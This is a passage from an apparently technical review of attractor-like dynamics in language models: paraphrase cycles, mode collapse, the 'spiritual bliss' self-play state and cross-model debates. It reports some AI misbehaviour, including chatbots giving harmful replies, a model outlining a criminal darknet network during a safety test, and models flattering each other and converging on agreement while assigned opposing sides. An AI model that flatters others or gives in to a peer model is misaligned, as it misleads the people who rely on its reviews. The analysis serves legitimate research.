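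The models used limit what the result can mean. GPT-2 has had no post-training, and the category of bad sentences included off-topic and degenerate text as well as harmful text. Most outputs were bad from the first sentence, so they could not show a turn from good to bad behaviour. Some of the results may also have a simpler explanation. "Is the Earth flat?" shares the word "flat" with the undesirable phrases, and a weak model that repeats words from its prompt will tend to agree with the question. Asking the same models whether the Earth is round would help to separate the two explanations.

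### Larger models and real conversations

The May paper adds Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, and reports correct predictions of timing (immediate or delayed) in 19 of 21 cases. The sentence check covered only the six small models, so the independent evidence does not cover Pythia-12B.

Johnson and Huo also followed the flat-Earth question through the layers of Pythia-12B. Their measure is x = C·(D − B), where C is now the average vector of the conversation, and a positive value favours the bad answer. It was close to zero at the input, slightly negative in the next few layers, and then grew to 405 times its early size by the last layer. For the control question it grew 25 times. They conclude that the preference for the bad answer develops inside the network and is not present in the word vectors. This is evidence against word overlap at the input as a complete explanation,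 although later layers could still be copying words. The factor of 405 is hard to interpret because the early value is near zero, which inflates the ratio.

The evidence from still larger models does not test the formula. With Llama-3.1-70B, Johnson and Huo examined how output on a flat-Earth prompt alternated between repetitive and irregular patterns as the sampling temperature rose. They had no access to the internal vectors of commercial chatbots, so they relied on two reports by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The first found harmful content in 53% of 1,200 responses from ChatGPT-4o. The second tested ten chatbots with conversations that escalated towards planning violence, and the share of harmful responses ranged from 31% for Claude to 100% for Perplexity. Johnson and Huo match features of these results to terms in their formula, but almost any account of chatbot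 failures would predict some of those features, such as the variation in harm between topics.

Their claim to have made a prediction in advance rests on a Stanford collection of chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm. They posted an earlier version of the theory in April 2025, eleven months before the logs became public. They derive three expectations from it: past bad content should matter more than the length of the conversation, a bad message from the user should be a strong trigger, and bad replies should tend to follow one another. Across 207,443 assistant turns, the odds ratio for a bad reply was 4.7 for the share of earlier content that was bad, 2.7 for a bad user message just before, and 1.04 for conversation length, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Bad replies also clustered within conversations more than they would in shuffled data.

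These are substantial regularities, but the analysis used the Stanford team's labels and no vectors, as the paper acknowledges, so it can't test the dot-product condition. The advance prediction was about the direction of the effects, not the value of n* for any conversation. The paper argues that no rival account fits the order of the three odds ratios. That order is weak evidence, because the size of an odds ratio depends on its units, and a share of past content has different units from a single yes-or-no event. Differences between conversations would also produce a strong effect of past content. If some people discuss delusional ideas for weeks and others only briefly, past bad content identifies the first group and so predicts more bad content. The Waluigi mixture also predicts that bad content from either speaker makes further bad content more likely.

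The February paper accepts that post-training could move B and D far enough apart to make good behaviour permanent, but adds that a new topic or a hostile prompt could restore the condition for a change. The theory therefore fits both a model that turns bad and one that never does, unless someone measures the vectors beforehand. Neither paper measures them for a delayed change in a post-trained assistant, although other researchers have measured drift away from the assistant character in models of this kind.

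## Repetition, paraphrase cycles and mode collapse

Generated text can lose variety in two ways that are easy to confuse. Repeated runs of one prompt may give nearly the same text because the model puts most of its probability on a few continuations, or runs that start from different texts may become alike after many steps. Only convergence from different starting points is evidence of an attractor, but most published measurements of lost variety come from repeated runs of a single prompt.

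### Literal repetition

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) showed that searching for the most probable text tends to produce bland, repetitive passages, and proposed nucleus sampling as a remedy. Xu and colleagues (2022) attributed these loops to self-reinforcement, in which a model tends to repeat the preceding sentence and each repeat makes another more likely. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites both findings as background to its work on paraphrasing.

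Self-reinforcement makes loops last much longer. If a model has a constant 10% chance of breaking off after each repeat, the loop lasts ten repeats on average. If the chance instead starts at 10% and halves with every repeat, 81% of loops never end. In a real model the chance stops falling once the repeats fill the context window, so a loop can last forever only under greedy decoding or truncated sampling, which can reduce the chance to zero.

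### Two-step cycles in paraphrasing

Wang and colleagues found a subtler kind of repetition, which appears even when the model cannot see its earlier outputs. They had eight models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds, with only the latest version in the prompt. The models were Mistral-7B, two sizes of Llama 3, three sizes of Qwen2.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The starting texts included 1,000 English sentences, 300 English paragraphs and 400 Chinese sentences. In each round, they sampled ten candidates at temperature 0.6 and kept the most probable one.

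The chains could have produced 15 different wordings, but they settled into alternating between two. In one example, rounds 7 and 9 both begin "In this way, the filibuster serves as a safeguard", while round 8 has "In this manner, the filibuster acts as a protection".

To measure the pattern, they used edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one text into another, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If T_i is the text after round i and d is this distance, the periodicity score is

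τ = 1 − average of d(T_i, T_(i−2)).

A score of 1 means that every text is identical to the one two rounds before. For English sentences, the score was 0.60 with Llama 3 70B, 0.81 with GPT-4o and 0.86 with Qwen2.5-7B. A text that had simply stopped changing would also score close to 1, so the score alone does not show a cycle. Comparing every round with every other gives better evidence. Even rounds resembled other even rounds, and odd rounds resembled other odd rounds, more than the two groups resembled each other.

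The cycle was hard to break. It persisted when the program picked one of four prompts at random each round, and when it switched among GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Higher temperatures made the texts differ more, but the alternation remained until the output became nonsense. Prompting for more varied grammar lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.67.

Wang and colleagues also edited 5% of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while inserting or deleting words lowered it to 0.66 and swapping words lowered it to 0.62. These results show how well the pattern tolerates continual noise. Testing recovery would require making one edit and then letting the chain run without further edits.

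### Why the cycle has two steps

Wang and colleagues attribute the cycle to self-reinforcement and to paraphrasing being reversible, since if B is a paraphrase of A, then A is a paraphrase of B. They found similar cycles in other reversible tasks, with a score of 0.87 for back-and-forth translation. But the self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues described requires earlier repeats in the context, and here the context contains only one text.

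A fixed ranking of wordings is enough to produce the cycle. Suppose a model ranks the acceptable versions of a sentence as A, B, C and so on, and cannot return its input unchanged. It rewrites A as B and every other version as A, so the chain runs A, B, A, B. If the model must avoid its last two texts, the chain runs A, B, C, A, B, C. Wang and colleagues found such a three-step cycle when they showed the model the previous text as well as the current one.

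This explanation also fits the result with alternating models, if the models rank wordings similarly. It predicts a weaker cycle when the program stops choosing the most probable candidate, and periodicity did fall when Wang and colleagues chose among the candidates at random.

If the choice is deterministic, A and B together form a strict attractor, and every version of the sentence lies in its basin. Each sentence has its own pair because the chain preserves meaning, so the finding is about wording and gives no reason to expect texts on different subjects to converge. A direct test of the basin would start chains from several human paraphrases of one sentence and check whether they all reach the same pair.

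### Loops that settle and loops that wander

The prompt's instruction strongly affects whether a loop settles. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) ran two 50-round loops from the same sentence about music, using an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model at temperature 0.8. One prompt asked for a slightly more natural version with exactly the same meaning. The other asked the model to summarise the text and then negate its main idea in an abstract way. Tacheny compared the texts using embeddings, vectors that represent meaning, and calibrated the similarity scores against human judgements.

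In the rewriting loop, similarity between consecutive texts was between 0.82 and 0.95, and similarity to the original sentence levelled off near 0.75. In the negation loop, similarity between consecutive texts was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the original was mostly below 0.2. Tacheny calls the rewriting loop contractive and the negation loop exploratory.

Strictly, contraction means that chains from different starting points move closer together, so an experiment with a single starting sentence cannot show it. Tacheny defines an attractor as the centre of any stretch of a chain in which the texts stay similar, so even a slowly drifting chain would have one. The rewriting chain had five, two or one such stretches, depending on the threshold. The prompt also told the model to preserve the meaning, and much of the similarity therefore shows only that the model followed its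 instructions.

More surprisingly, Tacheny saw no alternation in the negation loop, even though negating an idea twice could have restored it, much as paraphrasing twice nearly restores a wording. This is likely because each abstract summary discards detail that the next round cannot recover.

### The telephone game

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, came closer to a proper test because they used 20 starting texts with widely different properties. Each text passed through 50 model calls, and each call received only the text from the call before and an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. They tested six models and ran five chains for each combination of text, instruction and model, for a total of 1,800 chains. They measured the toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length of the text at every step.

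For each property they fitted a straight line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

final = a + s × initial.

If s lies between −1 and 1, applying the line a + sx repeatedly leads to the value a / (1 − s), called the attractor's position. Its strength is 1 − |s|. For example, with a = 0.1 and s = 0.2, texts that start at 0 and 1 reach 0.1 and 0.3 after one chain, and 0.12 and 0.16 after two. Both approach 0.125, and the strength is 0.8.

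By this definition, every combination of model, task and property had an attractor. Attraction was strongest when the model continued the text and weakest when it rephrased the text. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties, and its values quickly collapsed into a narrow peak near zero.

This measure of strength shows how little a chain's final value depends on its starting value, not how closely the final values agree. If the final texts were unrelated to the initial ones, s would be zero and the strength would be 1, even if the final values were scattered over the whole range. For positivity, the final values from the two Llama 3 models had two separate peaks, but the straight line still gives a single attractor. The toxicity result is more convincing because the final values were also close together.

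A model that writes harmless text whatever it reads would produce low toxicity from the first step, without gradual attraction. Perez and colleagues therefore compared the texts after one step with those after many. The distributions usually kept changing after the first step, especially in open-ended tasks, so some of the changes accumulated. When the models wrote texts inspired by earlier ones, Mistral-7B was less toxic than Llama 3 8B after one step, but Llama 3 8B was much less toxic after nine, so choosing a model by its one-step result would have meant using the more toxic one for a long chain.

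### The history of mode collapse

Mode collapse occurs when a model gives a few similar outputs where many different ones would be reasonable. Researchers use the term for more than one kind of lost variety. For example, *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (Du and Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) applies it to behaviours ranging from explicit loops to runs that converge too early.

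Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) popularised the term "mode collapse" for language models. The post compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a version tuned to follow instructions. When asked whether bugs are real, the tuned model gave nearly the same evasive answer every time, often assigning more than 99% probability to a token. When asked for a random number from 0 to 100, it usually favoured 97, 33 or 42, while davinci's probabilities were fairly even. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the output quickly became nonsense.

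The post also claimed that these repeated answers were attractors. Its author edited the answer about bugs partway through and let the model continue with greedy decoding. After most edits, the answer returned to the conclusion that each individual must decide whether bugs are real, but one edit led to a different conclusion. The author had not found similar behaviour in davinci, even at low temperatures.

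That experiment does test for a return after a disturbance, but the question stayed in the context throughout and could have produced the familiar conclusion on its own. To find out whether it did, an experimenter would have to remove or change the question after the answer had begun.

An anecdote in the same post comes closer to showing convergence from different starting points. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, recalled a model that the company had trained too hard to write positive text. Whatever story it was given, it eventually described a wedding party. In at least one case, it ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding. If his recollection is accurate, weddings were an attractor for all the prompts OpenAI tried, which came from a collection of fiction.

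*Mysteries of mode collapse* originally attributed the collapse in text-davinci-002 to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. The post now opens with a correction, because its author later learned that the model had not been trained with RLHF. According to a 2023 follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated samples. The follow-up found more collapse in that model than in RLHF models, some of which produced more varied outputs than base models.

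### How similar are repeated answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured mode collapse on a much larger scale. They chose 100 of about 26,000 open-ended questions that people had asked chatbots, and sampled 50 answers to each question from each of more than 70 models, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. They describe 25 of the models in detail. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same question had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

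Answers to unrelated questions had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, far below 0.8, but any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore looked at pairs of answers that respond to the same question with different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of same-question pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. The models do repeat themselves, but a good part of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

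The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues describe a large group of answers about a river and a smaller one about a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label those answers, 90% mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving, with many rarer ideas making up the rest. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has a usable sample of human answers, so it is unclear whether the models are less varied than people on this question.

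These measurements compare independent answers to the same prompt. They show how narrow each model's distribution is, and the similarity between models shows that their distributions overlap. The measurements do not show how a text changes over successive steps, so they do not test for an attractor.

### Causes and remedies

Post-training can narrow the range of a model's answers even when dynamics during generation play no part. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) attributes this narrowing to typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text.

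A short calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose training maximises an answer's rating minus β times a standard measure of how far the model has moved from its original probabilities. The solution multiplies each answer's original probability p by exp(rating / β) and rescales the results to add up to one. If several answers are equally good but raters add α × log p for familiarity, the new probabilities are proportional to

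p^(1 + α/β).

Suppose a model chooses among eight equally good jokes, one with an original probability of 30% and the others with 10% each. If α/β is 2, training cubes these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises the most likely joke to 79%. Dividing the temperature by three would have the same effect if the model sampled whole jokes instead of tokens.

Zhang and colleagues counter mode collapse by asking the model for several answers, for instance five jokes about coffee, along with the probability of each. In creative writing this increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking directly, and more capable models benefited more. The probabilities may not be what helps, because *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as simply asking for all the answers, or worse.

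If a prompt can recover variety, that variety is still present in the model. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that when models predict how groups of people behave, a distribution stated in words is usually more accurate than one built from repeated answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces the failure to sample from a described distribution to instruction tuning, and finds this failure directly in the logits.

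Schaeffer and colleagues also increased variety by rewording the request for a metaphor. With their most effective prompts, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, although the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how narrow a model's choices are during a single answer. At each step they calculated the entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible token. The branching factor is

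B = exp(average entropy per token).

The branching factor can be read as the effective number of options at each step. Four equally likely tokens give a factor of 4, while two tokens with probabilities of 88% and 12% give 1.44.

Yang and colleagues found that post-training reduced the branching factor of Llama 2 and Llama 3 models by a factor of two to five on several writing and reasoning tasks. The drop could be much larger at the start of an answer, for example from 12 to 1.2. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, imitation of example answers reduced the branching factor by 42% and preference training reduced it by 21%, compared with 15% and 26% in the 13-billion-parameter version. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites one study that found most of the loss of diversity occurred during preference training, and another that traced a stock story about a character named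 Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one model's post-training data.

The branching factor also tended to fall as an answer grew longer, in both base and tuned models. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a text with random tokens. The branching factor rose sharply, then fell again as the model continued. Sending an agent an unexpected message, such as news that part of its plan had become impossible, also raised the branching factor.

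After the random tokens, the model's text became predictable again, which resembles a return to an attractor. As a model writes more, its own text narrows down what can plausibly follow. The experiment does not show that the text returned to its earlier subject or meaning, or that different runs became alike.

The branching factor doesn't show whether runs end in the same place or whether a model can leave a pattern of behavior. If a model uses its first token to choose between two stories with equal probability, then recites the chosen story exactly, its branching factor over 100 tokens is only 2^(1/100), or about 1.007, yet half the runs end in each story. A model that chose among 20 equally likely words at every step would have a branching factor of 20, even if it remained hostile whichever words it picked.

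Yang and colleagues also report that accuracy falls when they keep the first 25 or 200 tokens of an answer and resample the rest. They interpret this to mean that the model has committed to a path. But if the kept beginnings are a fair sample and the settings stay the same, the new endings come from the same distribution as the old ones, so average accuracy should not change. The drop must therefore come from something else in the procedure, such as how they chose the answers to restart.

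### Does lost variety help good behaviour last?

A narrow distribution can give good behaviour limited protection by making random sampling less likely to select a poor token. On science and mathematics questions, loosening the sampling settings lowered Llama 3 70B's accuracy from 78.0% to 63.5%, but its tuned version's accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%.

Rare failures hardly affect these measures of variety. Suppose that on each turn an assistant gives the same harmless reply with 99.9% probability and one harmful reply with 0.1% probability. The branching factor over whole replies is 1.008, compared with exactly 1 if the harmful reply were impossible. Fifty samples of one turn would miss the harmful reply 95% of the time, but 63% of 1,000-turn runs would include it at least once.

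A distribution can also be narrow around bad behaviour. The branching factor falls as a model continues its own text, whether or not that text is good, and the output of a repetition loop is very predictable but useless. If a conversation has already turned hostile, a narrow distribution could make the hostility last longer. Measurements of variety on ordinary prompts can't show whether this happens, because they don't start from bad states.

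The toxicity result from the telephone game is the most relevant evidence, since toxic texts became harmless like the rest. But each model call received only the latest text, so a toxic passage disappeared from the context once a model rewrote it. In an ordinary conversation, the passage would stay in the context and could influence every later reply.

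## What happens when models talk to each other

When two copies of a model talk to each other, no person changes the subject or ends the conversation. Each reply depends only on the opening instructions and the text the models have already written. This setup, called self-play, is closer than an ordinary chat to the closed systems studied in dynamical systems theory. The best-known claim that a language model has an attractor comes from self-play.

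### The "spiritual bliss" state

A system card is a developer's published report on a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, describes conversations between two copies of the model that were given minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". Anthropic counted words in 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long.

In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies quickly began to discuss consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and used spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, and many included Sanskrit, strings of emoji or blank space that stood for silence. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

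Anthropic gave the range of 90% to 100% only for the philosophical opening, and wrote "most" for the spiritual ending. Later accounts often apply the range to the whole progression. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, write that more than 90% of conversations passed through all the phases, and the forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* gives a figure of about 100%.

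The vocabulary was quite uniform across the 200 conversations. "Consciousness" appeared 96 times per conversation on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. The emoji averages are less representative. A spiral emoji appeared 15 times per conversation on average, but one conversation contained 2,725 of them, about nine tenths of the total.

All these conversations had nearly the same opening, so their similar endings are weak evidence of an attractor. Anthropic's automated safety tests are better evidence because they started from specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. In about 13% of these tests, the model entered the same state within 50 turns. In one, an auditor tried to elicit dangerous behaviour, and Claude began by laying out a criminal network with darknet servers and hidden payments. By the end it was writing Buddhist phrases about a gateless gate, which were harmless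 but no more useful.

The other 87% of the tests have two possible explanations. Some starting points may lie outside the basin, or every conversation may be drifting slowly towards the same ending. If conversations had a constant 0.28% chance of entering the state on each turn, 13% would enter it within 50 turns and half within about 250. Only longer tests could distinguish between these explanations. Anthropic also did not report whether conversations ever left the state, or whether they returned to it after an interruption.

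One variation on the experiment suggests that the ending depends on the copies being unable to stop. When Anthropic let them end the conversation at any time, they ended it after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before any spiritual language, emoji exchanges or silence.

### Different endings in later models

Anthropic compared several models on this test in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. It ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model, opening with variations on "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The endings differed considerably:

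| Model | Ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

Spiritual bliss disappeared in the 4.5 generation and later models. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary that estimates values from Anthropic's charts, puts single-emoji endings at about 65% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model of that generation.

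The subjects also changed from model to model. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. Haiku 4.5 mostly discussed the conversation itself, Opus 4.6 discussed whether the exchange was a performance, and Mythos Preview discussed its uncertainty about its own experience. Emoji per conversation ranged from 1,306 for Opus 4.1 to 0.2 for Opus 4.5.

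Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June, lists no section on self-play. Neither does the July card for Opus 5 or the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, so these three newer cards do not extend the comparison.

Conversations end differently from one model to the next, which is compatible with attractors because each model has its own weights and therefore its own transition rule. But an attractor found in one model is a poor guide to the next model. The models do share a loss of direction. According to Anthropic, some pairs began by inventing a small task but dropped it within a few turns. They then either signalled that the conversation should end or drifted into repetitive loops.

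Much of this has a simple explanation: the conversation runs out of material, but the set-up requires more turns, and each polite goodbye prompts another. In one Mythos Preview conversation, the copies wrote a sonnet together and then exchanged several final farewells, each followed by another symbol. Opus 4's early exits also fit this explanation. It does not explain why one model fills the extra turns with talk of cosmic unity and another with complaints that it cannot finish.

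### Why the bliss state appears

Ko and Geiping credit the essayist Scott Alexander with one proposed mechanism, in which each copy returns a slightly intensified version of its partner's tendencies. Suppose each reply contains g times as much of some quality, such as warmth, as the message before it. If g is 1.1, the quality grows about 17-fold in 30 replies, unless it reaches some limit first. If g is 0.9, it shrinks to 4% of its original level. A small change in training that moved g below 1 would therefore prevent conversations from ending in bliss, which would fit the disappearance of bliss after Opus 4.1. Deliberate training against bliss would look the same from outside.

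This mechanism also predicts less drift when the partner does not echo the model. The lower rate in Anthropic's task-based tests is consistent with that, but those tests also used different prompts and lengths, so they do not isolate the partner's effect. A cleaner test would keep the opening fixed and replace one copy of the model with a partner that always replied plainly.

Models talking to each other do not always amplify a given tendency. In Ko and Geiping's debates, a judge model scored flattery from 0 to 1. Between the first three turns and the last three, flattery rose from 0.35 to 0.53 in GPT-4o mini but fell from 0.35 to 0.17 in Claude Haiku 4.5. Models without an assigned side also did not take more extreme positions as the debate went on. Anyone who explains amplification by echoing therefore has to specify which tendencies a particular model amplifies.

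Another explanation, which the blogger Nostalgebraist proposed in 2025, is that post-training only partly defines the assistant character, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training data. Ko and Geiping add that, without a human partner, the character may settle into whatever mode training reinforced most. They also cite work on an "Assistant Axis" inside models, which found that conversations about a model's own nature are especially likely to move it away from its usual character. This explanation fits the larger effect of open-ended prompts and the changes between versions. But it does not predict which patterns will fill the gaps, so it would fit almost any ending.

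Falling entropy is a more limited explanation. Yang and colleagues found, using the branching factor, that a model has fewer plausible ways to continue a text as the text grows. In Ko and Geiping's debates, the vocabulary of the replies also became less varied as the turns passed. The overlap in wording between successive replies rose to between 0.67 and 0.85 for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, on a scale where 1 means complete overlap. For Grok and Claude it rose only from about 0.13 to 0.2. Similarity in meaning stayed flat or fell, so the models were reusing words while the content kept changing.

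This narrowing can explain why conversations end in repeated phrases or single emoji, but not why Opus 4's repetitions were spiritual. Explaining that requires something specific to the model, such as a tendency that its copies amplified. Both may contribute, but the evidence does not show how much.

Opus 4 may also have preferred the state and steered towards it. When Anthropic showed the model its transcripts, it described them as joyous and wrote that such conversations should continue. But a model can describe a text favourably without having steered towards it, and copies that could leave the conversation usually left before that stage.

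### Debates between different models

Ko and Geiping's study, published in June 2026, covers both self-play and conversations between different models. Each conversation began with a neutral statement about one of 20 topics, such as school uniforms or the death penalty. The instructions gave one model a view in favour and the other a view against, and the two debated for 20 turns. The main comparison covers seven models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1, Qwen 3.5 and Nemotron. Claude Opus 4.5 took part only in self-play, for ten turns.

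They turned each reply into an embedding with 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic. The embedding of a model's last reply is its endpoint. To see how far a partner changes a model, they drew a line from the model's self-play endpoint to its partner's self-play endpoint on the same topic. The partnerward pull measures how far along this line the model ends up in a mixed debate:

α = (m − s_A)·(s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|².

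Here s_A and s_B are the self-play endpoints of models A and B, and m is A's endpoint after a debate with B. A value of 0 means that m is no further along the line than s_A, and a value of 1 means that it is as far along the line as s_B.

Claude Haiku had the lowest average pull, at 0.266, and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, at 0.665. Ko and Geiping conclude that Haiku resists its partners and GPT-4.1 nano is malleable. Haiku's figure covers five partners. Haiku drew four of them further towards itself than they drew it, and with the fifth, Qwen, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. GPT-4.1 nano's figure comes from a single partner, GPT-4o mini, so it is weak evidence of how nano behaves with others.

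The pull also needs a baseline, because random variation alone makes it positive. Suppose A and B are the same model and partners have no influence on each other. Then s_A, s_B and m are three independent draws from one distribution. Swapping s_A and s_B turns α into 1 − α without changing the probabilities, so the average of α is one half. For different models the baseline is lower, but it stays above zero as long as A's endpoint varies from run to run. Ko and Geiping report no such baseline.

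A model that varies more between runs will look more malleable. This may inflate GPT-4.1 nano's value, since its endpoints were much more scattered than GPT-4o mini's. It is unlikely to explain Haiku's strength against GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash, because Haiku's endpoints were more scattered than theirs, which should have made Haiku look like the weaker partner.

Another measure, contraction, compares the distance between two models' endpoints in a mixed debate with the distance between their self-play endpoints. The mixed-debate distance was 23.6% smaller on average, ranging from slightly larger for Grok and Gemini Flash to 68% smaller for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano. Random variation does not produce contraction on average, so this is better evidence that models become more alike. Some of the contraction may come from shared subject matter, because two replies at the end of the same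 debate address the same points, while the self-play endpoints come from separate debates that may have moved on to different ones.

Models also moved in directions unrelated to the line between their endpoints. This off-axis drift averaged 0.817 of the line's length. For this measure, Ko and Geiping calculated a baseline of 0.752 by substituting the model's self-play endpoint from another topic, so the drift was only slightly larger than the ordinary variation between topics. Off-axis drift can also hide the effect of the pull. For example, Haiku drew Nemotron strongly along the line, but the distance between the two fell by only 4%.

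### Habits that spread and positions that do not

The changes in conversational habits are easier to interpret than distances between embeddings. The judge model estimated how much of each reply commented on the conversation itself. In Haiku's debates, this share rose from 7% in the first three turns to 48% in the last three. The share was also higher for Haiku's partners than in their self-play, by 15 percentage points on average. In a debate with Gemini Flash Lite about phones in schools, one of Haiku's replies questioned whether the two models had really tested their consensus or were only reinforcing it. Gemini's reply praised the observation and began to comment on the discussion in the same way.

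Anthropic's self-play test found the same habit with a different prompt. Half of Haiku 4.5's open-ended conversations were mainly about the conversation itself. The agreement between the two studies is good evidence that the habit comes from the model rather than the debate format.

Flattery also spread between models. Gemini Flash Lite, Qwen and GPT-4o mini raised their partners' flattery scores most, and a debate about school uniforms between Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o mini ended with the two repeatedly praising each other and arguing little. Across all the debates, agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.69 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the share of rebuttals fell from 16% to 6%, even though the instructions gave the models opposing views. If two models review each other's work under similar conditions, their agreement late in the conversation may be weak evidence that the work is sound.

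To track the models' stated positions, Ko and Geiping asked them after each turn to rate statements about the topic from 1 to 5. Models with no assigned side settled at different positions, with Grok more supportive of the proposals and Haiku below the midpoint. In mixed debates, Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to move towards neutral from either side. GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal sometimes came to support it, while Grok stayed strongly supportive. Grok's replies could grow closer to its partner's in embedding space while their positions stayed apart, so contraction does not necessarily mean one model has persuaded the other.

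### Are the endpoints separate basins?

Ko and Geiping describe each model's self-play endpoints as an attractor-like basin. Their main numerical evidence is a separation score that exceeds 1 for every model. They interpret a score above 1 to mean that the distance from a model's endpoints to those of the nearest other model is greater than the spread of the model's own endpoints.

Let W_A be the spread of model A's endpoints, meaning their average squared distance from their centre μ_A, and define W_B and μ_B in the same way for model B. For any endpoint a of A and any endpoint b of B,

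a − b = (a − μ_A) + (μ_A − μ_B) − (b − μ_B).

Squaring this and averaging over all pairs removes the cross terms, because deviations from a centre average to zero. The mean squared distance between the two sets is therefore

|μ_A − μ_B|² + W_A + W_B.

The separation score divides this quantity by W_A, after choosing the model B that makes it smallest:

score = 1 + (|μ_A − μ_B|² + W_B) / W_A.

The score can't fall below 1, and it exceeds 1 whenever B's endpoints vary at all, even if the two centres coincide. If the centres coincide and the spreads are equal, the score is exactly 2, so comparing a model's endpoints with themselves would give 2.

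The reported scores run from 1.50 to 4.08, and four of the eight are below 2. Using the spreads in the paper's appendix, it is possible to work out what each score would have been if the model's centre had coincided with its rival's:

| Model | Reported score | Score with coinciding centres | F-ratio | Spread at last turn ÷ spread at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 2.99 | 4.10 | 0.60 |
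| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 1.52 | 2.14 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 1.24 | 0.98 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 1.50 | 2.06 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus | 1.84 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 2.59 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.77 | 1.31 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 1.23 | 0.94 | 1.48 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 1.19 | 0.79 | 1.51 |

Gemini Flash has the highest score mainly because its endpoints are tightly grouped and its rival's endpoints are twice as spread out. It is also the nearest rival to each of the other seven models, partly because the measure favours rivals with a small spread.

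The appendix also gives a score based on the distance from one model's centre to the other model's endpoints. This score always equals the first score minus 1, so it isn't a separate check. It still includes the spread of the other model's endpoints, so two identical sets of endpoints would score 1. Four of the eight models score below 1.

The F-ratio is more informative. It divides the variance between the models' average endpoints by the variance within one model's endpoints, so it would be zero if all the models had the same average endpoint. It is below 1 for five of the eight models, so their endpoints vary more across topics than the average endpoint varies across models.

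The sets can be separate even when the F-ratio is low, because in 384 dimensions a model's spread adds up over many directions, while the difference between two centres lies along only one. For example, the squared distance between the centres of Grok and Gemini Flash is about five times what chance would produce with 20 endpoints each. The models end in different places on average, but the study's two-dimensional plots exaggerate this difference because they keep about 35% of the variance between models and only 3% to 10% of the variance within each one.

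Even in the plots, the grouping is loose. Ko and Geiping calculated a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie much closer to their own group than to any other. Grouping the endpoints by model gave 0.07, better than random labels but close to zero, and grouping them by topic gave −0.03. Ko and Geiping take this as evidence that the model matters more than the topic, but subtracting each topic's average had already removed most of the differences between topics.

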